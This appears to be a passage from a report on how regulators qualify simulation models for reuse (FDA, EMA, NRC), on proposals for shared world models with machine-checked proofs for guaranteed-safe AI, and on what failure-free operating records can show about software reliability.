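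Much like V&V 40, the UN's guidelines for validating automated driving systems grade how critical a simulation is by combining the possible consequences for human safety with the influence of the simulation's results on the driving system.

Suppose a car maker has validated its braking model on dry asphalt and uses it to simulate a pedestrian stepping into the road. At 50 kilometres an hour, with a friction coefficient of 0.8, the car needs about 12 metres to brake to a stop. On ice, with a coefficient of 0.15, it needs about 66. The dry-road tests do not show that the model can predict how the tyres will behave on ice. The car maker would have to test the model on ice before using it there, or limit its approved use to roads like those it tested.

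### Are the ratings too subjective?

Two experts can reasonably disagree about a rating, as the Drug B example shows. A manufacturer also has an incentive to rate the model's influence as low, because it then needs less evidence. Brent Craven, an FDA adviser, acknowledged in the webinar that justifying the amount of evidence is sometimes "somewhat subjective", and that V&V 40 does not produce a numerical score for final credibility.

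Szabó, who works for a simulation software company, argues in *Trustworthiness in Simulation* that credibility standards check whether engineers carried out suitable activities, not whether the predictions are reliable enough for the decision. A company could meet every target for documentation and number of samples and still have a model whose error exceeds the safety margin.

The FDA's final adequacy assessment partly addresses this objection because it compares the predictions with safety limits. But the guidance sets no general limit on the probability of a wrong decision. Setting one would be hard because validation tests measure the model's error only under the conditions tested, so someone would still have to judge how much larger the error could be under other conditions. Under the framework, manufacturers must at least write this judgement down, and if they submit the plan early,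 the FDA can challenge it before they pay for the tests.

Use of the framework is also uneven. An ASTM standard on simulating stents encourages a risk-based approach to verification and validation, but allows other methods.

### The cost of assessing a model again

Much of the earlier assessment can still count when a model is applied to a new question. If a manufacturer uses its stent model for a larger size, for example, the code verification results still apply if the program version is unchanged. The manufacturer has to check the numerical error for the new shape and decide whether the old laboratory tests are close enough to the new conditions. For a small change in size, this may take little more than a few simulations and a written argument.

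Donaldson did not expect the guidance to greatly change the evidence required for well-established uses. He thought it would most affect new uses of simulation, where companies and reviewers have less experience. The FDA's draft on AI likewise allows the agency to request minimal information about some low-risk models.

A manufacturer is more likely to need new experiments when a new use differs greatly from the conditions already tested, even if nobody has found anything wrong with the model.

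## Models accepted for use by many projects

Regulators usually reassess a model for each product, but in a few programmes they assess it once and let many companies rely on the result. These programmes are the closest precedents for a shared library of world models.

### The FDA's tools for medical devices

Device makers often rely on the same questionnaires, laboratory methods and simulations. FDA review teams used to evaluate these tools separately in every submission. Under the Medical Device Development Tools programme, described in FDA's *Qualification of Medical Device Development Tools* (2023), reviewers should accept a qualified tool for its stated context of use without checking its suitability again.

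Anyone can apply, including a university with no device of its own, and there is no fee. The applicant first proposes a context of use, criteria for the tool's performance and a plan for collecting evidence. The FDA aims to answer within about 90 days. If it accepts the proposal, the applicant carries out the plan and the FDA compares the results with the criteria. It can refuse a tool that does not meet them, or narrow the context of use to what the evidence supports.

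The context of use states what the tool measures or predicts, who uses it, at what stage of development, and within what limits. A tool for many types of device may need more evidence than a tool for one type, partly because any inaccuracy would affect more decisions.

For each qualified tool, the FDA publishes a summary of the evidence, the context of use, the tool's advantages and limitations, and the developer's contact details. It does not publish trade secrets, and the developer may charge for access. Qualification does not approve any device, and the team reviewing a device still weighs all the evidence about it. The FDA can reconsider a qualification if its basis changes.

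FDA's web page *Medical Device Development Tools (MDDT)* lists 21 tools qualified between October 2017 and February 2026. Many are patient questionnaires. Four are physical simulations, three for MRI safety and one for the force needed to pull a screw out of bone. One of the MRI tools predicts the temperature rise near a metal nail in the thigh bone during a scan at 1.5 tesla, using a specific female anatomical model and commercial software package. A company whose patients will be scanned at 3 tesla would have to provide its own evidence.

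The FDA also shares tools that it has not qualified. Its *Regulatory Science Tools Catalog* offers peer-reviewed tools from the agency's own laboratories, but the agency warns that it has not evaluated their suitability for any specific context of use. A company that takes a model from the catalog must therefore still justify using it.

### Tools for drug trials

The FDA has a similar qualification programme for tools used in drug development, which Congress wrote into law in 2016. It covers biomarkers, certain animal models and measures of how patients feel or function. The applicant submits a letter of intent, a plan and then the full evidence, and the FDA publishes its decisions. Once a tool is qualified, any drug company can use it for the qualified purpose.

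Formal qualification is poorly suited to models that keep changing as new data arrive. For these, the FDA can instead issue a "fit-for-purpose" determination, which it also publishes. In 2013 it issued one for an Alzheimer's disease trial simulator from the Coalition Against Major Diseases, a research consortium. The simulator predicts cognitive decline, placebo response and dropout rates in patients with mild or moderate disease. A company can use it to choose a trial's size and length, but not to show that a drug works.

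In Europe, the EMA has offered to qualify new methods since 2008 or 2009, according to *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development* (Balmus, Wang and colleagues, 2026). A developer requests advice or an opinion on a specific use, and the agency's experts ask questions about the evidence. The EMA publishes a draft opinion for comment before its committee on human medicines adopts the final one. The agency qualified the Alzheimer's simulator this way in 2013, also for designing trials.

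AIM-NASH uses AI to score liver biopsies in trials of drugs for MASH, a disease in which fat and inflammation damage the liver. The EMA qualified it in March 2025, and the FDA did so in December 2025. Pathologists often disagree about biopsy scores, so trials commonly use several pathologists. With AIM-NASH, one pathologist reviews the software's scores and decides whether to accept them. The EMA qualified a locked version, which does not learn from new biopsies, and a major change could require a new qualification.

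### A simulator in place of animal tests

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. An "artificial pancreas" measures their glucose continuously and uses an algorithm to calculate how much insulin a pump should deliver. Too much insulin can lower glucose to a dangerous level. Researchers at the University of Virginia and the University of Padova built a simulator to test these algorithms before anyone tried them on patients.

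The model tracks the glucose in the blood and fast-exchanging tissues (Gp) and in slower tissues such as muscle (Gt):

- dGp/dt = EGP + Ra − Uii − E − k1Gp + k2Gt
- dGt/dt = −Uid + k1Gp − k2Gt

Glucose enters the blood from the body's own production, mainly in the liver (EGP), and from the meal (Ra). The brain and red blood cells use some of it at a constant rate (Uii), and the kidneys remove some when its level is high (E). The terms with k1 and k2 describe the exchange between blood and tissue. Insulin reduces EGP and increases Uid, the amount of glucose the tissues use. Other equations describe digestion and the delay before injected insulin reaches the blood.

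*In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) describes 300 virtual patients, divided equally among adults, adolescents and children. Each has different values for the model's parameters, such as sensitivity to insulin. The simulator also reproduces the errors of three glucose sensors and the behaviour of two pumps, so it tests algorithms on late and inaccurate readings. The researchers checked the virtual patients against real ones, including children in a clinical trial and adults whose glucose had been deliberately lowered by doctors.

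The FDA accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials of these algorithms. Cobelli (2022), one of the developers, dates the acceptance to 18 January 2008. That April, the agency allowed a human trial for which the simulator provided the only preclinical evidence of safety and effectiveness. Kovatchev and colleagues argue that 300 varied virtual patients can represent the differences between people better than a small animal trial can. They stress that good simulated results do not guarantee good results in patients, so the simulator cannot replace clinical trials.

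According to Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues (2014) in *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*, the FDA also limited its acceptance of both the 2008 version and its 2013 successor to simulations of a single meal. Users can simulate several meals, but the results would not be realistic because each virtual patient's parameters stay fixed, whereas a real patient may respond to the same dose differently at breakfast and at dinner. The model also omits exercise, as *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients* points out.

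### What changed between versions

Resalat and colleagues (2019), in *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system*, report that the 2008 version underestimated hypoglycaemia, or dangerously low glucose. An algorithm that gave too much insulin could therefore have looked safer than it was. By the time Dalla Man and colleagues described the new version, 32 academic groups had used the old one and published 63 papers with its results.

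The 2013 version included new data on how the body uses glucose when glucose is low. It added glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose, and excluded virtual patients with implausible parameters. The developers also lowered the virtual patients' average baseline glucose from 140 to 120 milligrams per decilitre, to match the usual target in their recent clinical trials. They submitted this version to the FDA, which accepted it in 2013.

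A later version extends the simulation to a whole day. In *UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Goes From Single Meal to Single Day*, Visentin, Schiavon and colleagues (2018) added changes in insulin sensitivity during the day and the rise in glucose that many patients have around dawn. In the abstract, they mention FDA acceptance only for the 2013 version.

Other researchers can overlook which versions of a simulator the FDA accepted. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* describes tests on Simglucose, an open-source program that re-creates the simulator with 30 virtual patients. The paper cites the FDA's approval of the original as a reason to trust the simulation. But the FDA accepted particular versions from the original developers, and a rewrite can introduce new errors.

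### The EMA's opinion on Simcyp

One drug can raise the level of another in the blood by blocking the enzyme that breaks it down. Simcyp, a commercial program from Certara, simulates how the body absorbs, distributes and removes drugs, and can predict the size of this effect. EMA's *Qualification Opinion for Simcyp Simulator* (2025), adopted on 24 July, qualifies version 19 for six enzymes and three uses:

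1. A company has tested its new drug together with a strong blocker of an enzyme, and wants to predict the effect of weaker blockers.
2. The new drug itself competes for an enzyme. The company has tested its effect on one sensitive drug and wants to predict its effect on others.
3. The new drug permanently disables the enzyme instead of competing for it, and the company has done the same kind of test.

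Every accepted use requires a clinical study first. Certara had also proposed a fourth use, in which the simulation would replace the study. The EMA asked whether the proposed conditions were sufficient, and its final opinion excludes this use. The opinion covers only healthy white adults who take the drug by mouth while fasting or receive it intravenously, and only average effects, because Simcyp underestimated the differences between people by about a factor of two. The EMA did not assess whether the program's code was correct.

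The EMA challenged Certara's original measures of accuracy because they did not account for differences in the size and quality of the clinical studies. The final analysis used 220 studies. For drugs that compete for an enzyme, Simcyp overestimated the average increase by a factor of about 1.06, with a further variation of about 18 per cent between prediction and observation. If Simcyp predicts that a drug's level will rise to 1.5 times normal, correcting for both errors gives a likely range of roughly 1.1 to 1.9. That is reassuring if harm would begin at double the normal level, but a prediction of 1.8 would not be, because its range is about 1.3 to 2.3.

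The analysis pools data from all six enzymes, although some have far more than others. These are the studies in the EMA's full set:

| Enzyme | Studies of competition | Studies of permanent disabling |
|---|---|---|
| CYP1A2 | 42 | 0 |
| CYP2C8 | 7 | 10 |
| CYP2C9 | 19 | 3 |
| CYP2C19 | 15 | 13 |
| CYP2D6 | 34 | 10 |
| CYP3A4/5 | 64 | 29 |

The opinion therefore covers permanent disabling of CYP1A2, even though there was no study of it. The EMA considers pooling plausible because the biology is similar, but advises extra caution where data are few. The user is responsible for showing that the case falls within the opinion's limits and that the predictions are accurate enough for the decision.

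The EMA's opinion does not automatically cover newer versions of the Simcyp Simulator. Their users may be able to keep the EMA's method for calculating uncertainty, but may have to repeat the calculation. *Assessing Cross-Version Simcyp Simulator Prediction Performance Using a Bioequivalence Framework*, a poster by Jamei, Brochot and colleagues (June 2026), reports that versions 20 to 24 give predictions equivalent to version 19's. This evidence is useful, but it comes from Certara and does not by itself extend the EMA's opinion.

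### Nuclear topical reports

The NRC has long approved analysis methods for use at many reactors. For example, a fuel supplier might develop a program that predicts how hot the fuel would get if a reactor lost cooling water. The supplier describes the method's equations, assumptions and comparisons with experiments in a "topical report". NRC staff review the report and write a safety evaluation that lists the limitations and conditions of their approval. The supplier then issues an approved version that includes this evaluation, and removes trade secrets from the public copy.

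A plant that wants to use the method cites the report in its licence application and shows that it meets each condition. NRC staff can then focus on whether the method applies to that plant, without reviewing the method again. If the approval covers one fuel design up to a stated power, a plant that wants to run the same fuel at a higher power must either stay within the limit or give the NRC evidence for exceeding it.

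This is similar to how an integrator checks a component against its safety manual, except that the supplier writes the safety manual and the regulator sets the conditions of a topical report.

### What the schemes share, and how well they work

All these regulators accept a model for a narrow use and leave each new user to show that its case fits that use. They also usually accept a fixed version, which creates a problem for software that changes often. Certara had released five newer versions of Simcyp by the time it published its comparison. Balmus and colleagues note that there is still no guidance on managing models that update continuously.

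The limits are also easier to find in some schemes than in others. The EMA published Simcyp's exclusions and the code for its uncertainty analysis. The diabetes simulator is not among the FDA's 21 qualified device tools, so it has no public summary in that programme. Dalla Man and colleagues mention its single-meal limit near the end of their paper.

In most of the medical cases, people can still catch a model's mistake later, because clinical trials follow the diabetes and Alzheimer's simulations and a pathologist reviews AIM-NASH's scores. Nobody can check a nuclear accident analysis this way, since that would mean causing a serious accident in a working reactor. The NRC relies instead on smaller experiments, cautious assumptions and limits on where a plant can apply the method.

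There is little evidence on how often companies use these tools or how often the tools mislead them. The FDA has qualified two or three device tools a year on average, but its list does not show how many submissions relied on each one. The diabetes simulator has the best record of use. According to Balmus and colleagues, its developers reported that six insulin algorithms had advanced to clinical practice since its acceptance, and that two were cleared in both the United States and Europe. These successes do not show how many unsafe algorithms the simulator identified, or whether animal tests would have identified any that it failed to identify.

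## The case for shared world models with machine-checked proofs

A company that uses a model from a regulator's list relies on the experts who judged the evidence for that model. If the evidence were a proof that a computer can check, the company could run the check itself. Supporters of guaranteed-safe AI hope to build and share world models on this basis.

### Why a recipient need not trust the author

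Most evidence for a reused component depends on the people who reviewed the code, kept the service record or issued the certificate. Even an honest record of a careful process is indirect evidence, because quality also depends on how well people carried out the work, as *The Use of Formal Methods* points out.

A proof concerns the product itself. Suppose a library contains a model of a water tank that can hold 1,000 litres. Water flows in at up to 2 litres a second, and a controller closes the inlet within 5 seconds of the volume reaching 980 litres. At most 10 more litres can enter, so the tank never contains more than 990. The proof covers every rate of inflow from 0 to 2 litres a second, whereas tests could try only some of them.

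A proof about a real system might have millions of steps and take an AI weeks to find. But as with Kind 2's certificates, a small, sound checker is enough to catch a false proof, whether it came from a competitor, a stranger or an AI that nobody understands. This suits a library, whose users may never meet its contributors. When someone edits a model, users can also rerun the old proofs to see which ones no longer work.

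As with Lean, the recipient still has to trust the checker and make sure the theorem states the right thing. But the theorem may be far shorter than the proof. For the tank, the theorem takes only a few sentences.

### What the standards already accept

DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, lets aircraft developers replace some reviews and tests with proofs. Brown, Delseny and colleagues, in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, described the draft in 2010. It set three conditions:

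- The notation must have a precise mathematical meaning.
- The method must be sound.
- The developer must describe and justify every assumption, such as the range of the input data or the behaviour of the target computer.

The last condition would have helped on Ariane 5. A proof that horizontal bias always fitted into 16 bits would have needed an assumption about the rocket's trajectory, and anyone reusing the proof could have read that assumption.

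Developers can use proofs to check, for example, that requirements are consistent or that code meets its detailed requirements. If they prove something about the source code, they must also show that it holds for the compiled program. Brown and colleagues expected testing to remain mandatory and to be the main way of verifying the compiled program. People must also review the translation of requirements into formal notation. AdaCore's *Compliance with DO-178C/ED-12C Guidance* acknowledges that the company's proof tools cannot verify that the requirements are correct.

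Measuring how much of the code the tests exercise makes no sense for a proof, so DO-333 substitutes four other activities, which *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) explains. Developers confirm that they have verified each requirement completely and justified the assumptions. They check that the requirements specify an output for every input condition, and that no output depends on an input it should not. Finally, they manually review the code to find any that no requirement calls for.

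Airbus had already agreed with the authorities to replace some unit tests with proofs for parts of the critical software on the A380, A350 and A400M. An engineer states what must be true before and after each function runs, and a tool tries to prove that the code complies. Moy and Ledinot report that this takes less effort overall than unit testing, especially because it makes maintenance easier. This is the companies' own account, but it describes production software. NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies* gives applicants and authorities worked examples of three kinds of formal method applied to a flight guidance system, though it does not cover a complete certification.

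For industrial plant, the IEC published TS 61508-3-2 in 2024. It defines an "assurance point" as two items, each software or documentation, and a property of the pair that is open to mathematical proof. For example, the items could be a specification and a program, and the property that the program meets the specification. Successful use of assurance points increases the software's systematic capability. The IEC notes that a full proof may be too complex for an assessor to check reliably, a problem that a machine checker could greatly reduce.

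Both documents are about software. Under DO-333, facts about the software's environment are assumptions in a proof, and engineers have to justify them by other means.

### A guarantee relative to a world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes including a mathematical model of the system's surroundings, called a world model, in the proof. Without one, a proof can only relate a system's inputs to its outputs. It could show that the controller orders the inlet to close at 980 litres, but not that the tank will not overflow. Using the model, the verifier can prove that the system meets its safety specification in the model, or put an upper limit on the probability that it will not. The AI system can remain a black box if the verifier can show that its outputs are safe.

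Dalrymple and colleagues rank approaches to world models by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded:

| Level | World model | Basis for trusting it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are implicit in the training data and the AI system | No separate model to examine |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Comparison of its predictions with data |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic models of cause and effect | Tests of whether it gives enough weight to particular models made by people |
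| 3 | One or more probabilistic models of cause and effect, perhaps written with AI | A full audit by human experts |
| 4 | A model of real phenomena, linked to the laws of physics | A proof that it is a sound abstraction of those laws |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | No model needed |

A sound abstraction leaves out detail but allows for everything the detailed system could do. The tank model allows any inflow rate up to 2 litres a second rather than predicting the rate from moment to moment, so a result proved for all those rates holds for the real tank as long as its inflow stays in that range. The same method could apply to people. The model would specify a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier would have to show that the system is safe for all of them. Proving anything useful gets harder as that set gets wider.

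One project can combine a strong model of its machinery with a weaker model of its users. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want the combined model to represent the uncertainty and domain of applicability of each part. They also suggest enforcing the domain of a physics-based model by having the safety specification require that the system never leave the conditions in which the theory is accurate. For the tank, this would mean keeping the inflow at or below 2 litres a second.

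### How small errors in the model add up

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for what a proof is worth when the model may be wrong. Suppose the probability of a model error is at most ε at each step. The verifier has proved that a policy, or rule for choosing actions, is safe in the model for n steps. The policy is then safe in the real world if the model is right at every step, so:

P(safe for n steps) ≥ (1 − ε)ⁿ

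For ε = 10⁻⁶ and n = 100,000:

(1 − 10⁻⁶)^100,000 ≈ e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.905

Over 100,000 steps, or about 28 hours at one step per second, the policy is at least 90.5 per cent likely to be safe. Over a year, the guaranteed probability falls almost to zero. The system may still be safe, because many model errors are harmless, but the proof no longer provides useful assurance. Guaranteeing 99.9 per cent over 100,000 steps would require an ε of about 10⁻⁸.

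The formula applies only if ε is an upper limit on the chance of an error at each step, given no earlier errors. If ε limits only the overall chance at each step, and the errors could be related in any way, the bound is instead 1 − nε, or 90 per cent, which makes little difference here.

Finding a trustworthy value for ε is much harder. The zero-failure formula for service records requires about 3 million steps without a model error to support a value of 10⁻⁶ with 95 per cent confidence. At one step a second, that takes only 35 days, but the conditions would have to resemble those in which the system will operate. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves expect powerful AI to create unprecedented situations.

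### ARIA's programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on this approach since mid-2024 through a programme called Safeguarded AI. The programme originally planned to develop specialised AI systems alongside mathematical tools. It also hoped to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a verifiable "gatekeeper".

In November 2025, the agency cancelled the machine-learning part shortly before applications closed. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that general-purpose models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary skills. The agency kept the open-source toolkit and broadened its purpose beyond controlling physical systems to include verifying software and hardware.

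In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's May 2026 thesis, programme director Ammann reports that £18 million moved from machine learning to the toolkit. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely than before.

The toolkit is meant to let many people and AI agents work on the same models, specifications and proofs. It would store them as structured objects with a version history instead of as text files. The database could reject a new theorem unless it came with a valid proof. If two sets of changes conflicted, users would see which constraint the changes violated. The toolkit would also keep certificates with the models they concern, along with counterexamples from failed attempts.

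Machine-checked proofs could ease a problem with shared models such as Simcyp, whose users may have to repeat some of the qualification work for each new version. In a library like ARIA's, a new version of a model could keep every proof that still passed the check, and users would know which of the rest needed attention. But the check would not show whether a changed parameter fitted reality less well than the old one.

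Ammann regards moving proofs between organisations as an unsolved problem. A regulator that receives a company's proof, or a team that builds on another's verified component, needs good reason to believe that the proof is about the system in question. A company may also want to prove that its product is safe without revealing the design. Zero-knowledge proofs may help, because they can convince a checker without disclosing confidential information, but they need further work for this purpose. The programme runs until the end of 2027, and the thesis mainly describes planned work.

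### Does the model match the world?

Critics accept that a checker can show what follows from a model, but they object that a proof provides no evidence that the model matches the world. For example, if someone installs a pump that delivers 5 litres a second, the old proof still passes every check, even though up to 25 litres can enter the tank after it reaches 980 litres, and the tank may overflow.

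Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification on part of the computer system that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars in 2021. Their proofs covered the logic of the design, but not the atmosphere, the parachute or a defective transistor. Some proposals for AI would require proofs that cover far more. For automated medical research, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a specification that limits how harmful a newly identified molecule could be. The world model would have to predict the molecule's effects on the human body. In 2022, a leading simulation of an exceptionally simple cell covered only 20 minutes of its life. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough, because the molecule's effects also depend on facts about human cells that have to come from data.

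In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) supported formal verification as one approach among several but thought many papers substantially overclaimed.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model should include its own uncertainty, so that a less reliable model gives a weaker guarantee. This works for uncertainties that someone has thought of. If the tank's designer allowed for an inflow of 5 litres a second, the proof would fail, and the designer would learn that the inlet had to close sooner. A designer who never considered a larger pump would get no such warning.

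Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, the world must be predictable enough to model. But a model good enough to find one plan that works may not be good enough for a safety proof, which has to cover everything the system might do. People may also be unable to audit such a model. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that models of human behaviour may involve this trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

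Proponents' most general reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. This is an advantage, as Ariane 5 shows. However, a test in real conditions can expose an assumption nobody has noticed. Filling the actual tank with the new pump could reveal the danger even if nobody had asked about the rate of inflow.

Monitoring can provide some of the same protection during use. Ammann wants systems to check whether new observations are consistent with the model, and some designs would include a backup controller. A flow meter could detect a flow of 5 litres a second and trigger an earlier shut-off. Monitoring helps only if engineers measure the right quantity and the system has time to respond.

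Some proponents would start more modestly, with software, hardware and communication protocols designed to be easy to verify, and leave biology for later. ARIA's leading idea for a first demonstration is a formally verified firewall to protect connections in power grids, water systems and air traffic control. Much of what the world model must describe would then be digital messages, which are easier to describe exactly than a human body.

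Some practical evidence for this approach comes from HACMS, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, which Ammann cites. In HACMS, verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. The result concerns the helicopter's resistance to hacking, not its flight. Ammann also notes that proofs have historically required too much effort for large systems. AI may reduce that effort, but people will still have to examine the specifications and assumptions carefully.

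## Does a good record carry over to a new use?

Industries differ on how much weight to give service history, which reflects a dispute about how much can be inferred from failure-free operation. A failure-free record is weaker evidence than one might expect of how a component will perform in the same use, and it may be no evidence at all of how it will perform in a new one.

### What failure-free hours show

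Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer can conclude from a test with no failures, supposing that the test resembles real use. They assumed that the software fails at random at a constant rate λ, and that the observer has no idea what λ is and gives every value equal weight. After t₀ hours without a failure, the observer reduces the weight of each value in proportion to the chance that software with that rate would have survived the test, which is e^(−λt₀). Scaled so that the total is 1, the weights become:

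p(λ) = t₀ e^(−λt₀)

The chance of surviving t more hours is e^(−λt) for a given rate. Averaged over the weights, it is:

R(t) = ∫ e^(−λt) × t₀ e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the result is one half. Software that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000, but only a 9 per cent chance of running for another 10,000.

Littlewood and Strigini concede that equal weights are unrealistic, because they treat absurdly high failure rates as seriously as low ones. But the result does not depend heavily on this choice. If the observer favours low rates with initial weights proportional to 1/√λ, another common way to represent ignorance, the probability of one half rises to 71 per cent. An even chance of surviving 10⁹ hours then requires 330 million hours of failure-free testing instead of a billion.

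An observer who wants to predict much further ahead than the record extends must be nearly convinced from the start. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the software must have an even chance of surviving a million hours, but the test lasts only 1,000. An observer whose prior beliefs are just strong enough to put the chance at 50 per cent after the test could have put it at 46 per cent before, a gain of four percentage points.

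### One unit for 114,000 years

A failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour means one failure in 10⁹ hours on average, or about 114,000 years of continuous operation for a single unit. Under the zero-failure formula used for service records, the unit would have to run three times that long without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no higher.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a stricter case, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission. They calculated that testing ten copies at once would take about 114,000 years to produce one failure, and testing 10,000 copies would take 114 years. They thought developers could rarely afford to test more than ten because fault-tolerant systems are so expensive.

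Finding and fixing faults during the test does not help enough. Butler and Finelli used failure data from an experiment on six programs to extrapolate how fast each would improve. One program would have reached the target after its developers removed 23 faults, but the last of these would have taken about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in tests of a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. Frequent faults tend to appear first, so the ones left are rare. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

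Systems that act rarely are an exception. If a system receives one input a day and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's expected test time falls to 1.3 years. This helps with functions such as an emergency shutdown, but not with a flight-control program that processes ten inputs a second. The tester also has to know the right answer to every input. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) later noted in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether testers can trust the simulator and the program that checks the answers.

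### What a pooled record assumes

A million cars that each run for 400 hours a year accumulate 10⁹ hours in two and a half years. Adding up their hours assumes that each hour is an independent trial of the same system, so the cars must all run the same software. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) calls for some road testing of every new version.

The hours must also be independent. This is harder to justify for software than for parts that wear out, because identical parts can fail at different times, while every copy of a program responds to the same input in the same way. If the cars spend their time on similar motorways in similar weather, later hours may test little that the first did not. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, studied a nuclear protection system and found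 that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic. If failures come in clusters, software with an unacceptable failure probability may be very likely to pass a long test.

### Adding evidence from development

Assessors usually know something about a component before it enters service. Bayesian statistics can combine this knowledge with the operating record, but normally requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Few assessors could justify such a distribution, and when the record contains no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the distribution chosen.

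Peter Bishop, Bev Littlewood, Andrey Povyakalo, Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and others developed conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this problem. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as 90 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below some value. The method then uses whichever prior distribution consistent with that statement gives the least favourable conclusion.

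*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies it to a self-driving car. In the United States in 2013, human drivers had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles, a rate p of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. The company aims for a rate ε 100 times lower. From design and verification evidence, the assessor is 90 per cent confident that the car has reached this goal, and wants to be 95 per cent confident that it is at least as safe as a human driver.

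In the least favourable case, the car has a 90 per cent chance of being exactly as safe as the goal and a 10 per cent chance of being very slightly worse than a human. These two possibilities are as hard as possible to tell apart. The odds that the car is safe enough start at 9 to 1 and grow with each mile without a fatality. After n such miles they are:

9 × e^(n(p − ε))

Confidence of 95 per cent means odds of 19 to 1, so n = ln(19/9) / (1.08 × 10⁻⁸), or about 69 million miles. The classical calculation, which ignores the development evidence, requires 275 million miles and would give only 53 per cent confidence after 69 million. The development evidence alone gives 90 per cent, and adding the 69 million miles raises it to 95. Classical and Bayesian confidence do not mean quite the same thing, but the comparison shows how each kind of evidence makes up for what the other lacks.

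The method does not always reduce the number of miles required. An assessor with only 10 per cent prior confidence would need 476 million miles. No number of clean miles can support a claim that the car is safer than the goal, because the assessor started with no evidence that it was.

The result therefore depends on how the 90 per cent figure is obtained. Zhao and colleagues suggest starting with the proportion of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that turned out to be free of safety faults, and then allowing for doubts about those data. They think this is more realistic for a simple safety subsystem that can stop the car than for the machine-learning software that drives it.

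### When the mix of demands changes

A failure probability depends on both the component and its operational profile. Suppose a software component fails on one in 10,000 demands of a particular kind and never on any other. In its old use, that kind makes up 1 per cent of demands, so the overall failure probability is 0.01 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶ per demand. In its new use, that kind makes up 30 per cent, so the same code has a failure probability of 0.30 × 10⁻⁴ = 3 × 10⁻⁵ per demand, thirty times as high.

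A component's record in its old use may not show that it would fail much more often in a new one. In 300,000 demands in the old use, about 3,000 are of a rare kind that sometimes makes the component fail, and it has a 74 per cent chance of handling them all without failure. In the same number of demands in the new use, about 90,000 would be of that kind, and the chance of no failures would be roughly one in 8,000.

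An assessor who knows the old and new demand profiles can correct for the change. No kind of demand has become more than 30 times as common, so the overall failure probability cannot have risen more than thirtyfold, as long as the demands within each kind are still much the same. To support a claim of 10⁻⁶ in the new use at 95 per cent confidence, the old record would need 90 million failure-free demands instead of 3 million. The correction fails if the new use includes a kind of demand that the old one never produced, as on Ariane 5, because even a longer record of the old use would contain no demands of that kind.

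It also fails if engineers do not know how to divide demands into kinds. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to measure the "stress" an environment puts on software. A bridge designer can test for a heavier load than the bridge will carry, but software that handles a heavy load may still fail on an unusual combination of ordinary inputs.

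Software that has no faults would still have none in a new use. *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* proposes combining evidence that software may be fault-free with evidence about its failure probability. But the old record may add little to the evidence that the software is fault-free. If an assessor is 90 per cent sure that the component in the example does not have the fault, 300,000 clean demands in the old use would raise that to only 92 per cent. The same number of clean demands in the new use would remove almost all doubt.

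Zhao and colleagues extend their method to a car that has driven 69 million miles in one city without a fatality and is about to move to another. The assessor again wants 95 per cent confidence that it is as safe as a human driver:

| Prior confidence that the new city is no more dangerous for the car | Further clean miles needed there |
|---|---|
| 100 per cent | None |
| 99 per cent | About 19 million |
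| 80 per cent | About 170 million |

The last figure is well over twice what the first city required. The assessor had direct evidence that the car had reached its safety goal in the first city, but for the second has only a belief that the two cities are alike. The same figures apply to a software update if the assessor is equally sure that the new version is no worse than the old one.

A longer record in the first city helps only up to a point. After billions of miles without a fatality, the least favourable explanation is increasingly that the first city is exceptionally safe for the car, which would make the record weak evidence about the second city. The mileage required there then starts to rise again. This is a worst case rather than a forecast, but it shows why extra hours in the old use cannot replace evidence that the new use is similar.

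### When the log omits the type of failure

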